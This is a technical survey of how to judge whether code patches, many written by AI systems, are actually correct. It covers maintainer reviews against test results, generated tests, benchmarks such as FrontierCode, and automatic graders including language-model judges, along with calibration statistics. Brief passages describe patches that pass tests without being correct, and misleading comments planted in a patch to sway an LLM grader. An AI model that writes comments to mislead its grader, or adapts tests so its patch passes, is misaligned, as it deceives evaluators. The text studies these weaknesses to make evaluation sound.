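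They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. For the AI patches, METR compared the share of tasks solved according to the tests with the share solved according to the maintainers. The maintainers' figure was 34.9 percentage points lower on average. METR then divided it by 68%, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two gaps imply these averages across the five models:

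| | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The AI patch passed the tests | 58% |
| The maintainers accepted it | 23% |
| The same, divided by 68% | 33% |

The adjusted gap was about 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that reviewer's strictness might explain some of the larger gap. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue.

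The AI systems also had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and newer models might do much better.

#### Which rejections concern behaviour

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. "Core functionality" means the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and "breaks other code" means it damaged something else in the project. Both concern semantic correctness. "Code quality" covers verbose code and departures from the project's conventions, so a patch rejected for that reason may still behave correctly. A small number of rejections had no documented reason.

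The kinds of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, which was also where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

The 24-point gap therefore doesn't measure how many passing patches are semantically wrong. To estimate that, an evaluator should count only the functional rejections and check them, ideally with a counterexample. Even this count could be too low, because a maintainer who sees that a patch needs rewriting for style may stop looking for bugs, and METR recorded only one main reason per patch.

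#### Whether dividing by 68% is fair

Dividing by 68% is meant to correct for noise in the maintainers' decisions. To see when it works, let g be the share of test-passing AI patches that deserve to be merged. Suppose that maintainers accept a share s of the deserving patches and a share f of the others. The share they accept overall is

a = g × s + (1 − g) × f,

which gives

g = (a − f) / (s − f).

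METR's calculation matches this formula if f is zero and s is 68%. From the averages above, a is about 39.4%, because the maintainers accepted roughly 23 of every 58 patches that passed. The estimate of g then depends heavily on how often they accept a patch that they should reject:

| Undeserving patches accepted (f) | Passing AI patches that deserve merging (g) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58% |
| 10% | 51% |
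| 20% | 40% |

METR's data can't be used to estimate f, the share of bad patches that reviewers accept, because that would require a set of patches known to be bad. Setting f to zero is optimistic, since experiments on reviewing show that people miss many faults, and it makes the AI patches look better than they are.

The correction also treats all 47 human patches as deserving acceptance. Some may have had real faults, or may fall short of standards that the project has since raised. If maintainers were right to reject some of them, s is higher than 68% and the adjusted AI score is too high. The adjusted score could instead be too low, because the human patches had already been through review and the maintainers may have recognised a few. If that made them more willing to accept human patches than equally good AI ones, s is lower than 68% for the AI patches.

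The small sample of 47 human patches adds more uncertainty. A 95% interval for their acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing by those values instead of 68% gives a gap of 15 to 29 points, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The existence of a gap is more certain than its size. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% progress or more. By that easier standard, the AI patches were still 23.8 points below their test scores before any correction.

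Dividing by 68% is therefore reasonable for comparing AI patches with human ones under the same reviewers. It's a poor way to estimate semantic correctness, because it applies one rate to every kind of rejection. If maintainers had rejected the human patches only over style, for example, the functional rejections would need no correction, and dividing would hide real faults. A better correction would use the share of human patches that the maintainers rejected for functional reasons.

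#### Patches that failed the tests

In its main results, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. For one issue (3.7%), a valid patch had failed the tests. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, and with 27 issues the 95% interval is about 1% to 18%.

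OpenAI's audit found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 16.4% of the same benchmark, which is still within that interval. The two figures also measure different things, because an over-strict test affects results only when someone submits a valid patch that breaks its unstated rule. Correcting for the one valid patch hardly changed METR's results.

### Generated tests against human labels

METR's maintainers mostly saw patches that had passed, so the study provides little evidence about faults that tests catch and people miss. The best evidence about those faults comes from older repair tools. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) collected 638 patches that 14 tools had produced for Defects4J, a set of real bugs from Java projects. All the patches passed the developers' tests. Earlier researchers, usually the tools' own authors,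 had checked the patches by hand and labelled 381 wrong and 257 correct.

The researchers then ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, on the developers' fixed version of each program. Each generator ran 30 times per bug with different random seeds and recorded the fixed program's behavior as the expected result. The researchers discarded tests that failed on the fixed program in any of three runs, which left about 4.5 million. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed any of these tests.

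| Human label | Failed a generated test | Passed all of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 274 (72%) | 107 (28%) | 381 |
| Correct | 16 (6%) | 241 (94%) | 257 |

If most of the labels are right, the 107 patches show the limits of the tests. Low coverage explains many of the misses. Test suites that exposed a wrong patch covered 84% of the branches in the buggy class on average, compared with 51% for the others. The tests did worst on Closure, a JavaScript compiler, where they caught only 9 of 37 wrong patches. Closure needs complex input data and most of its methods are private, so the generators had trouble reaching them, whereas people can read such code without constructing an input for it.

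#### The ten labelling mistakes

Ten of the 16 patches that the tests challenged were wrong. The authors who had labelled them correct confirmed this, and five said they had missed or underestimated the inputs that the tests used. The ten patches came from six of the 14 tools, so more than one team had mislabelled patches.

Two of them were attempts to fix Lang-43, a bug in a Java library's code for reading text patterns. They contained the same statement as the developers' fix but put it in the wrong place:

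```java
// developers' fix: moves on one character if the condition holds
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);

// wrong patch: moves on one character every time
next(pos);
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
```

The wrong version ran out of memory on ten generated inputs. A reader sees the right statement next to the right condition and no sign of a memory error in these lines. The other wrong patch put the statement another line higher.

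How the tests compared results also mattered. DiffTGen, an earlier tool that compares the values of variables, could not detect the Lang-43 fault because the crash left no value to compare. It caught 143 of the 381 patches labelled wrong, while the generated tests caught 274. Wu and colleagues caution that the tools also had different time limits and set up their tests differently, so DiffTGen's lack of crash checks may not explain the whole gap.

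#### The six false alarms

The other six challenged patches were acceptable, and the false alarms had causes familiar from differential testing. For Math-73, a bug in a numerical solver, a generated test set the solver's accuracy to about −1,397. The program compares this number with absolute values, so a negative accuracy makes no sense. A programmer would guess that from the variable's name, but the test generator had no information that ruled out negative values.

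For Math-93, the patch computed the logarithm of a factorial with a valid formula, while the developers' version looked up small cases in a table. For one input, the results were 15.104412573075518 and 15.104412573075516. A comparison that allowed for tiny rounding differences would have accepted both.

In two more cases, the patched program threw the right exception from a different function. The last two cases came from imperfections in the developers' own fixes. For Math-86, Arja, a repair tool that doesn't use AI, produced a patch that was arguably better than the developers' version. It failed because it reported an invalid number that their version silently ignored.

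Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3%. That figure includes 160 patches that were very unlikely to fail because their code was identical to the developers' fix apart from formatting and comments. Ten of the 97 patches that differed were wrong, so the six false alarms were among 87 correct patches, a rate of about 7%. This rate is a better guide for an evaluator whose patches rarely match the reference. The error rate for human labels should likewise be calculated over the 97 patches that differed rather than all 257, which makes it at least 10%.

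Human labels can also conflict with each other. Three tools produced the same patch for Chart-3, a bug in a charting library. The first tool's authors called the patch correct, the second's called it wrong, and the third's couldn't decide. Independent developers in the study by Le and colleagues also judged it wrong. After an email discussion, the second and third groups of authors agreed that it was correct.

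Generated tests conflicted with 16 labels, and ten of those labels were wrong, but that ratio won't hold everywhere. In the PatchDiff study, reviewers could not settle most of the differences they examined. A bug in a numerical library usually has a clear right answer, whereas a feature request often leaves details open.

### Benchmarks that ask whether a maintainer would merge

Some newer benchmarks try to grade patches as a maintainer would. In FrontierCode, by the AI company Cognition, a patch must work and be good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers turn their standards into criteria in advance, and tests, scripts and language models apply them. No maintainer reads the models' patches during grading.

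The criteria cover six areas:

- whether the patch solves the problem
- whether it breaks existing behaviour
- whether it passes the project's build, lint and style checks
- whether the tests that come with it fail on the old code
- whether it changes only what it needs to
- whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions

The first two concern semantic correctness. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to earn any points, and the others only affect its score. Blockers can include limits on scope or performance as well as functional checks.

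One task asks for a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the start of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly:

```cpp
// required by the maintainer
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// written by the model
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, but the model's version fails a merge-blocking criterion. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. That is a sensible reason not to merge the patch, but the patched program behaves correctly today, so rejecting it would be a false reject on a measure of semantic correctness.

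FrontierCode also tries to avoid rejecting valid patches over details like function names. On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests, or the application code, to fit the patch before the tests run. Patches like the pylint ones that solved the problem without `get_annotation` could then pass. But adapting a test to fit a patch could also remove the check that would have exposed a fault.

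Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, from October 2026, has 43% more blockers than the earlier version and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a model may have to fix both. This does concern behaviour, but a patch that fixes only the reported bug could still be correct under a narrow reading of the issue. The evaluator has to decide how much unstated work the issue requires.

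Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so those two were not compared on equal terms. Snorkel AI's similar benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, combines correctness with "taste" and lists a top score of 34.7%.

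Fable's 49.1% is an average of points, with zero for any patch that fails a blocker, so it is not the share of patches that are mergeable or the share that are correct. Since no patch can earn more than full points, at least 49.1% of the attempts must have passed every blocker. The share with correct behaviour could be higher still, because some of the patches that failed a blocker may have failed only on scope or style. An evaluator would need separate results for the functional criteria to measure that share.

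Maintainers also sometimes merge faulty code, as Flipt's developers did with `IsNotOneOf`, so merging doesn't prove that a patch is correct. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition often found edge cases that merged fixes had overlooked, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one of the fixes. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged version in 80% of the tasks.

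## Grading patches with similarity rules, classifiers and language models

Judging a patch carefully takes a person minutes at best, and a coding system can write thousands of patches in a day, so researchers have built automatic graders. Some compare how the program runs before and after the patch, some are trained on patches that people have labelled, and the newest use a language model. Most don't need a reference patch, so they can also grade fixes for bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

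### Comparing execution traces

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, built a grader called PATCH-SIM on a simple expectation. A correct patch should hardly change how the program runs on tests that already passed, but it should change how the program runs on tests that failed. PATCH-SIM works on traces, the sequences of statements that a program executes:

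1. Generate new test inputs.
2. Run them on the old program. If an input's trace is closer to that of a passing test, treat the input as passing, and if it is closer to that of a failing test, treat it as failing. Discard ties.
3. Run every test on the old and patched programs and measure how much its trace changes.
4. Reject the patch if the largest change on any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average change on the failing tests.

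The distance between traces a and b is

1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer trace),

where a common subsequence is one that deletions alone can produce from both traces.

Comparing a test's execution traces before and after a patch can make up for tests that check too little. One wrong patch to a Java charting library inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of a drawing method. The tests passed because they checked only that drawing raised no exception. But a passing test that used to draw a chart now drew nothing, and its trace changed enough to reveal the problem.

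PATCH-SIM would not catch the `==` patch to the shipping function. For orders of 10 and 50, the old program checks the condition and then returns 5, so the two traces are identical, although one test passes and the other fails. Every generated input is therefore equally close to both tests, and PATCH-SIM discards them all, including an order of 80. That leaves the two original tests, where the `==` patch changes only the failing test's trace, as a correct patch would.

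Xiong and colleagues tried PATCH-SIM on 139 patches from older repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. With so few correct patches, the true rate of false rejections could still have been about 10%. In the same paper, PATCH-SIM also rejected 16 of 194 developer patches (8.2%). Ten of those patches hardly changed the program's behaviour but made it run different statements, for example by calling another method that did the same job. AI patches that restructure code are likely to cause the same false rejections.

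### Learning from labelled patches

PATCH-SIM usually took five to ten minutes per patch. A classifier needs only the code and labelled examples to learn from. *ComPass* describes a recent classifier based on BERT, an early language model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers).

ComPass judges patches without running the program. It learns in two stages. The first uses pairs of code snippets that look different but behave the same, produced by 18 rewriting rules such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Training makes the vectors of each pair more similar and those of unrelated snippets less similar. In the second stage, ComPass combines the vectors of the old and patched code, partly by subtracting one from the other, and a small network learns to estimate the probability that the patch is correct. ComPass accepts the patch if this probability is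 above 50%.

ComPass classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches correctly. Its published rates imply that it accepted about 11% of wrong patches and rejected about 12% of correct ones. But developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, while repair tools wrote all the wrong ones. A rule that accepted every developer's patch and rejected every tool's would score 91% on this set but be useless for grading a tool. ComPass does not take a patch's author as input, but the patch's size and style may indicate whether a developer or a tool wrote it.

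ComPass's results on the patches from the PATCH-SIM study are more informative, because tools wrote all of those patches. The published rates imply that ComPass accepted about 10% of the wrong patches and rejected about 18% of the correct ones. It also did worse on unfamiliar projects, with 81% accuracy on the charting library when it learned only from other projects.

### Why a grader needs two error rates

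In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested earlier graders on a new set of patches. The patches came from PraPR, a repair tool fast enough to try every edit it can make, whereas many tools stop at the first patch that passes the tests. PraPR produced 1,988 plausible patches. Two people compared each one with the developers' fix, with a third helping to resolve disagreements, and they labelled only 83 as correct.

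A grader that rejected all 1,988 patches would be 95.8% accurate without accepting a single correct patch. Such imbalanced sets are common. *APPT* (2023) cites one in which 98.6% of 64,293 patches were wrong. An evaluator therefore needs to know the share of wrong patches that the grader accepts and the share of correct patches that it rejects. If a grader accepts a fixed share of patches at random, these two rates add up to 100%, so a useful grader's total must be well below that.

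The table adds ODS, a classifier that uses 202 hand-designed features of the code. The new sets are smaller than 1,988 because the ODS figures cover only the older part of the benchmark and PATCH-SIM did not support every project.

| Grader | Patches | Accuracy | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | New, 1,988 | 95.8% | 0% | 100% |
| ODS | Older, 902 | 88.9% | 34 of 654 (5%) | 66 of 248 (27%) |
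| ODS | New, 1,309 | 80.1% | 229 of 1,263 (18%) | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| PATCH-SIM | Older, 139 | 65.5% | 48 of 110 (44%) | 0 of 29 (0%) |
| PATCH-SIM | New, 503 | 43.1% | 283 of 493 (57%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

ODS classified 80% of the new patches correctly, but only 14 (6%) of the 243 patches it accepted were correct, compared with 84% on the older set. The share fell partly because ODS had higher error rates on the new patches and partly because few of them were correct. Even a grader that misjudged only 10% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones would accept about 75 correct and 190 wrong patches out of the 1,988.

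Ten correct patches are too few to measure how often PATCH-SIM rejects correct patches. Yang and colleagues also ran it on 175 developer patches, and it rejected 65 (37%), a much higher rate than the 8.2% in the original study. The two studies generated different tests. Since PATCH-SIM judges a patch by the largest change on any passing test, a large change on one test is enough for it to reject a correct patch.

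Several graders assume that correct patches stay closer to the original code than wrong ones, but this was also not true of the new patches. Textual similarity can be arbitrary. Replacing a condition with `false` has the same effect as deleting the block it guards, but the two edits had very different similarity scores.

### Whether a filter leads to more correct fixes

Error rates do not directly show whether a grader helps someone choosing a patch. Rejecting a correct patch does little harm if the next one is also correct, but a great deal if it was the only correct one. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, measured this with patches from ten repair tools. They checked whether the first plausible patch from each tool for each bug was correct, then repeated the check after filtering the patches. A filter helps if it removes a wrong patch that came before a correct one.

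| Filter | Correct first choices | Correct patches removed | Wrong patches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | – | – |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 197 of 589 (33%) | 223 of 1,348 (17%) |
| ODS | 58 | 429 of 589 (73%) | 1,071 of 1,348 (79%) |
| PRISM | 185 | 7 of 589 (1%) | 329 of 1,348 (24%) |

PATCH-SIM removed a larger share of the correct patches than of the wrong ones, so rejecting patches at random would have been better. It was at some disadvantage because on some projects it could use only the developers' tests.

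PRISM, Song and Oh's own filter, analyses the program without running it and looks for 66 kinds of change in behaviour, such as a new null-pointer error. Two patches show why this can work better than comparing text:

```java
// correct: now returns early only if there is no dataset
- if (dataset != null) {
+ if (dataset == null) {
      return result;
  }

// wrong: now calls a method on an object that does not exist
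- if (masd != null) {
+ if (masd == null) {
      result = masd.getMean();
  }
```

The edits look alike, and ODS rejected both. PRISM accepted the first and rejected the second.

PRISM's training also puts keeping correct patches ahead of removing wrong ones. It must keep at least 90% of the correct patches in its training data, and within that limit it removes as many wrong ones as it can. Song and Oh chose 90% because, in their experiments, that setting removed the most wrong patches without losing any fixes. If they tuned it on the same patches they report results for, the gain from 176 to 185 is somewhat overstated.

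### Language models as graders

*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model grader with tools that run code. One of those tools, Invalidator, runs extra tests and looks for signs of wrong behaviour. The grader, LLM4PatchCorrect, prompts StarCoder, a model with 7 billion parameters. The patches came from ten older repair tools and from RepairLLaMA, which is based on a language model. Human reviewers had labelled the patches that did not match a known fix.

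| Grader | Patches | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Older tools | 13% | 55% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 23% | 63% |
| Invalidator | Older tools | 65% | 8% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 88% | 11% |

Both did worse on the patches that a language model wrote. Invalidator's two rates on those patches add up to 99%, which is no better than guessing.

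LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that the older tools had fixed correctly. Williams and colleagues also compared the graders with a reviewer who inspects patches at random until the chance of having seen a correct one reaches 95%. On 76% of the bugs, that reviewer inspected no more patches than a user of LLM4PatchCorrect. The comparison disadvantages the graders because it assumes that their users inspect every wrongly accepted patch before reaching a correct one.

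StarCoder is far behind current models, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do. Results with newer models vary with the task. The models that voted on patches in the SWE-ABS study nearly always agreed with people, but they only had to spot differences from a reference patch. Those that graded security fixes in the 1Password study agreed with the researchers far less often. Neither study's agreement figure separates false accepts from false rejects.

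#### What running the code adds

In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the tools that run code recognised 51 correct patches that both learning-based graders rejected. The reverse happened only twice. But 127 of the 671 wrong patches were caught only by the learning-based graders. This fits how the tools work, because a tool that runs code tends to accept a patch unless it finds a violation, whereas a model can reject one because it looks suspicious. Running code also took longer, at about three minutes per patch for Invalidator compared with eight seconds for LLM4PatchCorrect.

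A language model with access to a copy of the project can both read the code and run it, as OpenAI's investigator agents did when they audited benchmark tasks. If the model flags a patch as possibly wrong, it can run the code to look for a counterexample, and an evaluator can require a counterexample for every rejection. This should reduce rejections of correct patches, but the model will then accept some wrong patches that it flagged and could not refute.

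#### Prompts and comments

The prompt can change what a grader measures. *ComPass* includes a comparison with GPT-3.5, whose prompt asked for a field named `is_overfitting` but defined 0 as overfitting and 1 as a genuine fix. A model that followed the field's name would give the opposite of the intended answer. The published scores match the dataset's totals only if the GPT-3.5 row treats correct patches as the positive class, unlike the rest of the table. On that reading, GPT-3.5 accepted 95% of the correct patches and about 73% of the wrong ones, but the contradictory prompt makes these rates hard to interpret. A field such as `verdict: correct` would have avoided the problem.

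Comments in the patch could also sway a model, much as incomplete comments made programmers more confident about wrong assertions. Here is the `==` patch with a comment that asserts it is right:

```rust
// Orders of 50 or more ship free, as the rule requires.
if total == 50 {
```

An evaluator can add comments like this to patches already known to be wrong and count how many verdicts change from reject to accept. The same experiment works for reworded prompts.

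#### Favouritism and shared errors

A model that grades patches might favour those written by models from its own family. To check for this, the evaluator should have people identify the wrong patches from each system, compare how often the grader accepts them, and repeat the comparison with a grader from another family. Overall acceptance rates are not enough to show favouritism, because one system may write better patches.

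Errors that the grader shares with the patch's author can do more damage than favouritism. Suppose a system writes 20 wrong patches, and the grader normally accepts one wrong patch in ten. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the system's, it will accept about two. But if the system misread the issue for ten of the patches and the grader misreads it the same way, it will accept those ten and about one of the others.

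Using a different company's model to grade patches may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Wu and colleagues warn that models with different names may share training data or interpretations. They suggest looking instead at where the models disagree and at counterexamples tied to the requirement. Having people check a sample of the patches that both the grader and the model that wrote them consider correct would reveal some shared errors.

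### Calibrating a grader before use

Before relying on an automatic grader, an evaluator can measure its errors on patches that people have labelled.

1. Decide what the grader's verdict will do. If it only sorts patches for human review, false accepts are tolerable. If it accepts patches on its own, they are not. Set limits on both error rates in advance.
2. Collect patches from the systems and projects where the grader will work, after the same tests and other checks. Old benchmark patches are a poor substitute, as the results for ODS show.
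3. Split the patches by task into a tuning set and a final set. If two patches for the same bug land in different sets, the final result may look too good. Splitting by project is stricter.
4. Have people label the patches without seeing the grader's verdicts. Record their agreement, for instance as kappa, and keep uncertain cases separate.
5. Choose the prompt, tools and threshold on the tuning set. Then fix them, along with the model version, and run the final set once.
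6. Report the counts behind both error rates and the number of uncertain cases. Break the counts down by the system that wrote the patch, and repeat the experiments with comments and reworded prompts.

When correct patches are scarce, a random sample may contain too few of them. With 83 correct patches in 1,988, a sample of 200 would include about eight. The evaluator can instead run the grader first, then have people label a random sample of the patches graded correct and another of those graded incorrect, as long as the labellers do not know the grader's verdict on each patch.

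Suppose the grader accepts 300 of 1,000 patches and rejects 700, and people label 100 from each group:

| | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Estimated correct in the whole group | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (300) | 80 | 20 | 240 | 60 |
| Rejected (700) | 10 | 90 | 70 | 630 |

The estimated false-accept rate is 60 out of 690, or 9%, and the false-reject rate is 70 out of 310, or 23%. Using the 200 labels without scaling them up would give 18% and 11%, wrongly making the false-accept rate the higher of the two.

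The sample size also limits the precision of the rates. If the grader misjudges 10 of 100 wrong patches, the 95% interval for its error rate on such patches is about 6% to 17%, so meeting a 5% limit would require a larger sample or a better grader. The evaluator should repeat the calibration whenever the grader, the patch-writing system or the kind of project changes.

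## Turning the checks into a verdict and a reported rate

Running the quickest checks first saves work, whether the evaluator needs a verdict on one patch or a rate across several hundred, because a patch that doesn't compile can be rejected without being read. After that, the right check depends on whether the patch should preserve the program's behaviour or change it.

### An order of checks

| Step | Patch that should preserve behaviour | Patch that should change behaviour | When to stop |
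|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile and lint | Every supported configuration | The same | At a compile error |
| 2. Run tests | The whole suite, on the old and new code | The reproduction test, then the whole suite | At a valid test that fails repeatedly |
| 3. Compare on generated inputs | The old program is the oracle for all valid inputs | The old program is the oracle only where the fix should change nothing | At a difference on a valid input, or after a number of inputs chosen in advance |
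| 4. Write new tests | Only for effects that step 3 can't observe | Values on both sides of every boundary in the requirement | When the tests reject every known wrong patch and accept the valid ones |
| 5. Read the patch | One person, looking for changes in side effects, timing and interface | Two or more people, working separately at first | When they agree, or record an uncertain verdict |
| 6. Prove | That the old and new versions match | That the new version meets a written specification | When the proof is complete or the time runs out |

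A counterexample ends the sequence at any step, as long as its expected result follows from the requirement. Automatic graders make enough errors that they are better used to decide which patches people read first than to replace a step.

Repair systems now run the early steps themselves. *EviACT* (2026) describes one that runs the tests for the reported bug first and runs the full regression suite only on patches that pass them. The system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compiles each edit with a memory-error detector, replays the crashing input and then runs the project's tests. If any of these fails, the model receives the output and tries again. Patches from such systems have already passed much of steps 1 and 2, so most of the new evidence will come from checks that the system had no access to.

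Step 3 needs a stopping point. If an evaluator can tolerate a difference on one valid input in 10,000, about 30,000 random inputs without a difference give 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, by the 3/n approximation. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) instead gives a limit on the number of random tests, beyond which more would add almost no coverage. Neither method suits coverage-guided fuzzers. For these, *STADS* (2018) estimates the probability that the next input will take a new path through the program. In its example, this probability had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. An evaluator can stop when the estimate drops below a chosen limit, but the estimate covers only faults that the fuzzer can recognise.

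Proof usually comes last because it takes a lot of work, and even a small patch can be hard to prove correct. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the effort a specification required depended on how much of the program it described, not on the size of the patch. For a short function without loops, though, a Kani check takes so little work that it can replace step 3.

Other checks are still needed after a proof is finished. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents writing security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The pipeline also compares outputs with published test values, tests the software against independent implementations and measures its timing, because these weaker checks can catch faults that the proof doesn't cover.

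### When one patch has had enough checking

Let q be the probability that a patch is wrong, d the probability that the next check would reveal the fault if there is one, and L the loss if a wrong patch goes into use. The next check is worth its cost c if

q × d × L > c.

Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of being wrong (q), a check has a 40% chance of catching a wrong patch (d), and the check takes $30 of someone's time. The check is worth doing if a wrong patch would cost more than $1,500. If the patch passes, q falls to about 3%, and a second check with the same cost and d is worth doing only if the loss would exceed about $2,450. In practice d often falls too, because a similar check tends to miss the same faults. With these invented figures, an evaluator would stop early on a patch to a log message but keep checking one that changes what every customer pays.

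Auditing earlier patches from the same system gives an estimate of q, and planting bugs gives an estimate of d. Releasing a change to a few users first lowers L. The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting a correct patch, which matters if a check produces many false alarms. For an irreversible loss, such as deleted data, requiring a fixed list of checks is safer than relying on an estimate of q.

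*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system Meta uses to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. A model first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident in production. AI-written changes normally qualify for automatic approval only if they are among the safest 20%. The threshold is the safest 50% for changes that come from an approved set of instructions with a good record. A language model then checks the change for risks such as logic errors. A change that fails at any stage goes to a person. Edits that follow fixed rules skip the individual review because people have already approved the rules.

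RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. However, RADAR selects changes that look safe, and those would probably have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed. Predicting risk also misses some harmful changes. In one example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents and misses the other 40%.

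### Recording the evidence for one patch

Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of information about every verdict so that others can check it. A good example is the SymPy patch from the PatchDiff study, in which the CodeStory system skipped the coordinate check whenever `evaluate` was off.

| What to record | For the SymPy patch |
|---|---|
| Where the tests came from and who saw them | SymPy's developers wrote the benchmark's tests. GPT-4o mini wrote an extra test after the patch was finished, with both patches in its prompt. |
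| Which behaviours they sampled | The extra test creates one point with an imaginary coordinate: `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`. |
| What the oracle was | The reference patch, which raises an error for this point. The old code did too, and the issue complained only about valid points. |
| How execution went | The extra test ran 20 times with each patch and got through PatchDiff's filter for flaky tests. |
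| How people settled the label | Incorrect. One researcher compared the issue, the test results and both patches, and consulted a second researcher about ambiguous cases. |

This verdict rests on more than a difference from the reference patch, because the third row shows that the old program and the issue support the same expected result. The first row is incomplete because an evaluator would need CodeStory's logs to see which tests it ran while writing the patch.

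Wu and colleagues don't combine the rows into a score, because strong evidence in one does not make up for a weakness in another. They also ask for the number of candidate patches the system produced, the rule for choosing among them, the limits on time and spending, and the cost of the checks. An evaluation should state whether it relied on a reference patch. A project with a new bug has no reference patch, so its oracle has to be a written contract, tests based on the requirement, preserved behaviour or a maintainer's judgement. Nobody has tested whether two people would fill in this record the same way, or whether it leads to better decisions.

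### From a sample of verdicts to a rate

RustAssistant removed 259 of 346 Clippy warnings (74.9%), but nobody checked whether those fixes preserved behaviour. An evaluator could correct the figure by auditing a random sample of the fixes. In a hypothetical audit, the evaluator grades 60 of the 259 fixes and finds that 53 preserve behaviour, 4 change it and 3 are uncertain.

If all three uncertain fixes changed behaviour, 53 of the 60 preserved it. If none did, 56 preserved it. The share of all 346 warnings that RustAssistant removed without changing behaviour is therefore between

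(259 / 346) × (53 / 60) = 66.1%

and

(259 / 346) × (56 / 60) = 69.9%.

These figures do not yet allow for chance in which 60 fixes the evaluator drew. The Wilson interval does. For a share p in a sample of n, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval is 77.8% to 94.2% for 53 of 60, and 84.1% to 97.4% for 56 of 60. Multiplying the lowest and highest of these bounds by 259/346 gives an overall range of 58.3% to 72.9%.

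The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly on small samples. If all 60 fixes had preserved behaviour, it would give 100% with no margin, whereas the Wilson interval would start at 94.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 results. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(53, 60).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the Wilson interval.

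The sample of 60 is nearly a quarter of the 259 fixes, so the plain formula slightly overstates the uncertainty about them. Replacing n with n(N − 1)/(N − n), where N is 259, approximately corrects this. If larger samples gave the same proportions, the results would be as follows.

| Fixes graded | Preserve, change, uncertain | Warnings removed with behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53, 4, 3 | 59.4% to 72.7% |
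| 120 | 106, 8, 6 | 62.5% to 71.8% |
| 180 | 159, 12, 9 | 64.0% to 71.2% |
| 259 (all) | 229, 17, 13 | 66.2% to 69.9% |

Doubling the sample would narrow the range from about 13 points to 9. Grading every fix would still leave a range of almost 4 points, all from the uncertain cases. Eventually, asking the packages' maintainers about those cases becomes more useful than grading more fixes.

The ranges apply only to these 259 fixes and assume that the graders made no mistakes. All the fixes come from ten packages, and many may involve the same few lints, so an evaluator would have to sample more packages to estimate a rate for Rust code in general. The sample is also too small to give separate rates for every lint category, because it would contain only about five `style` fixes.

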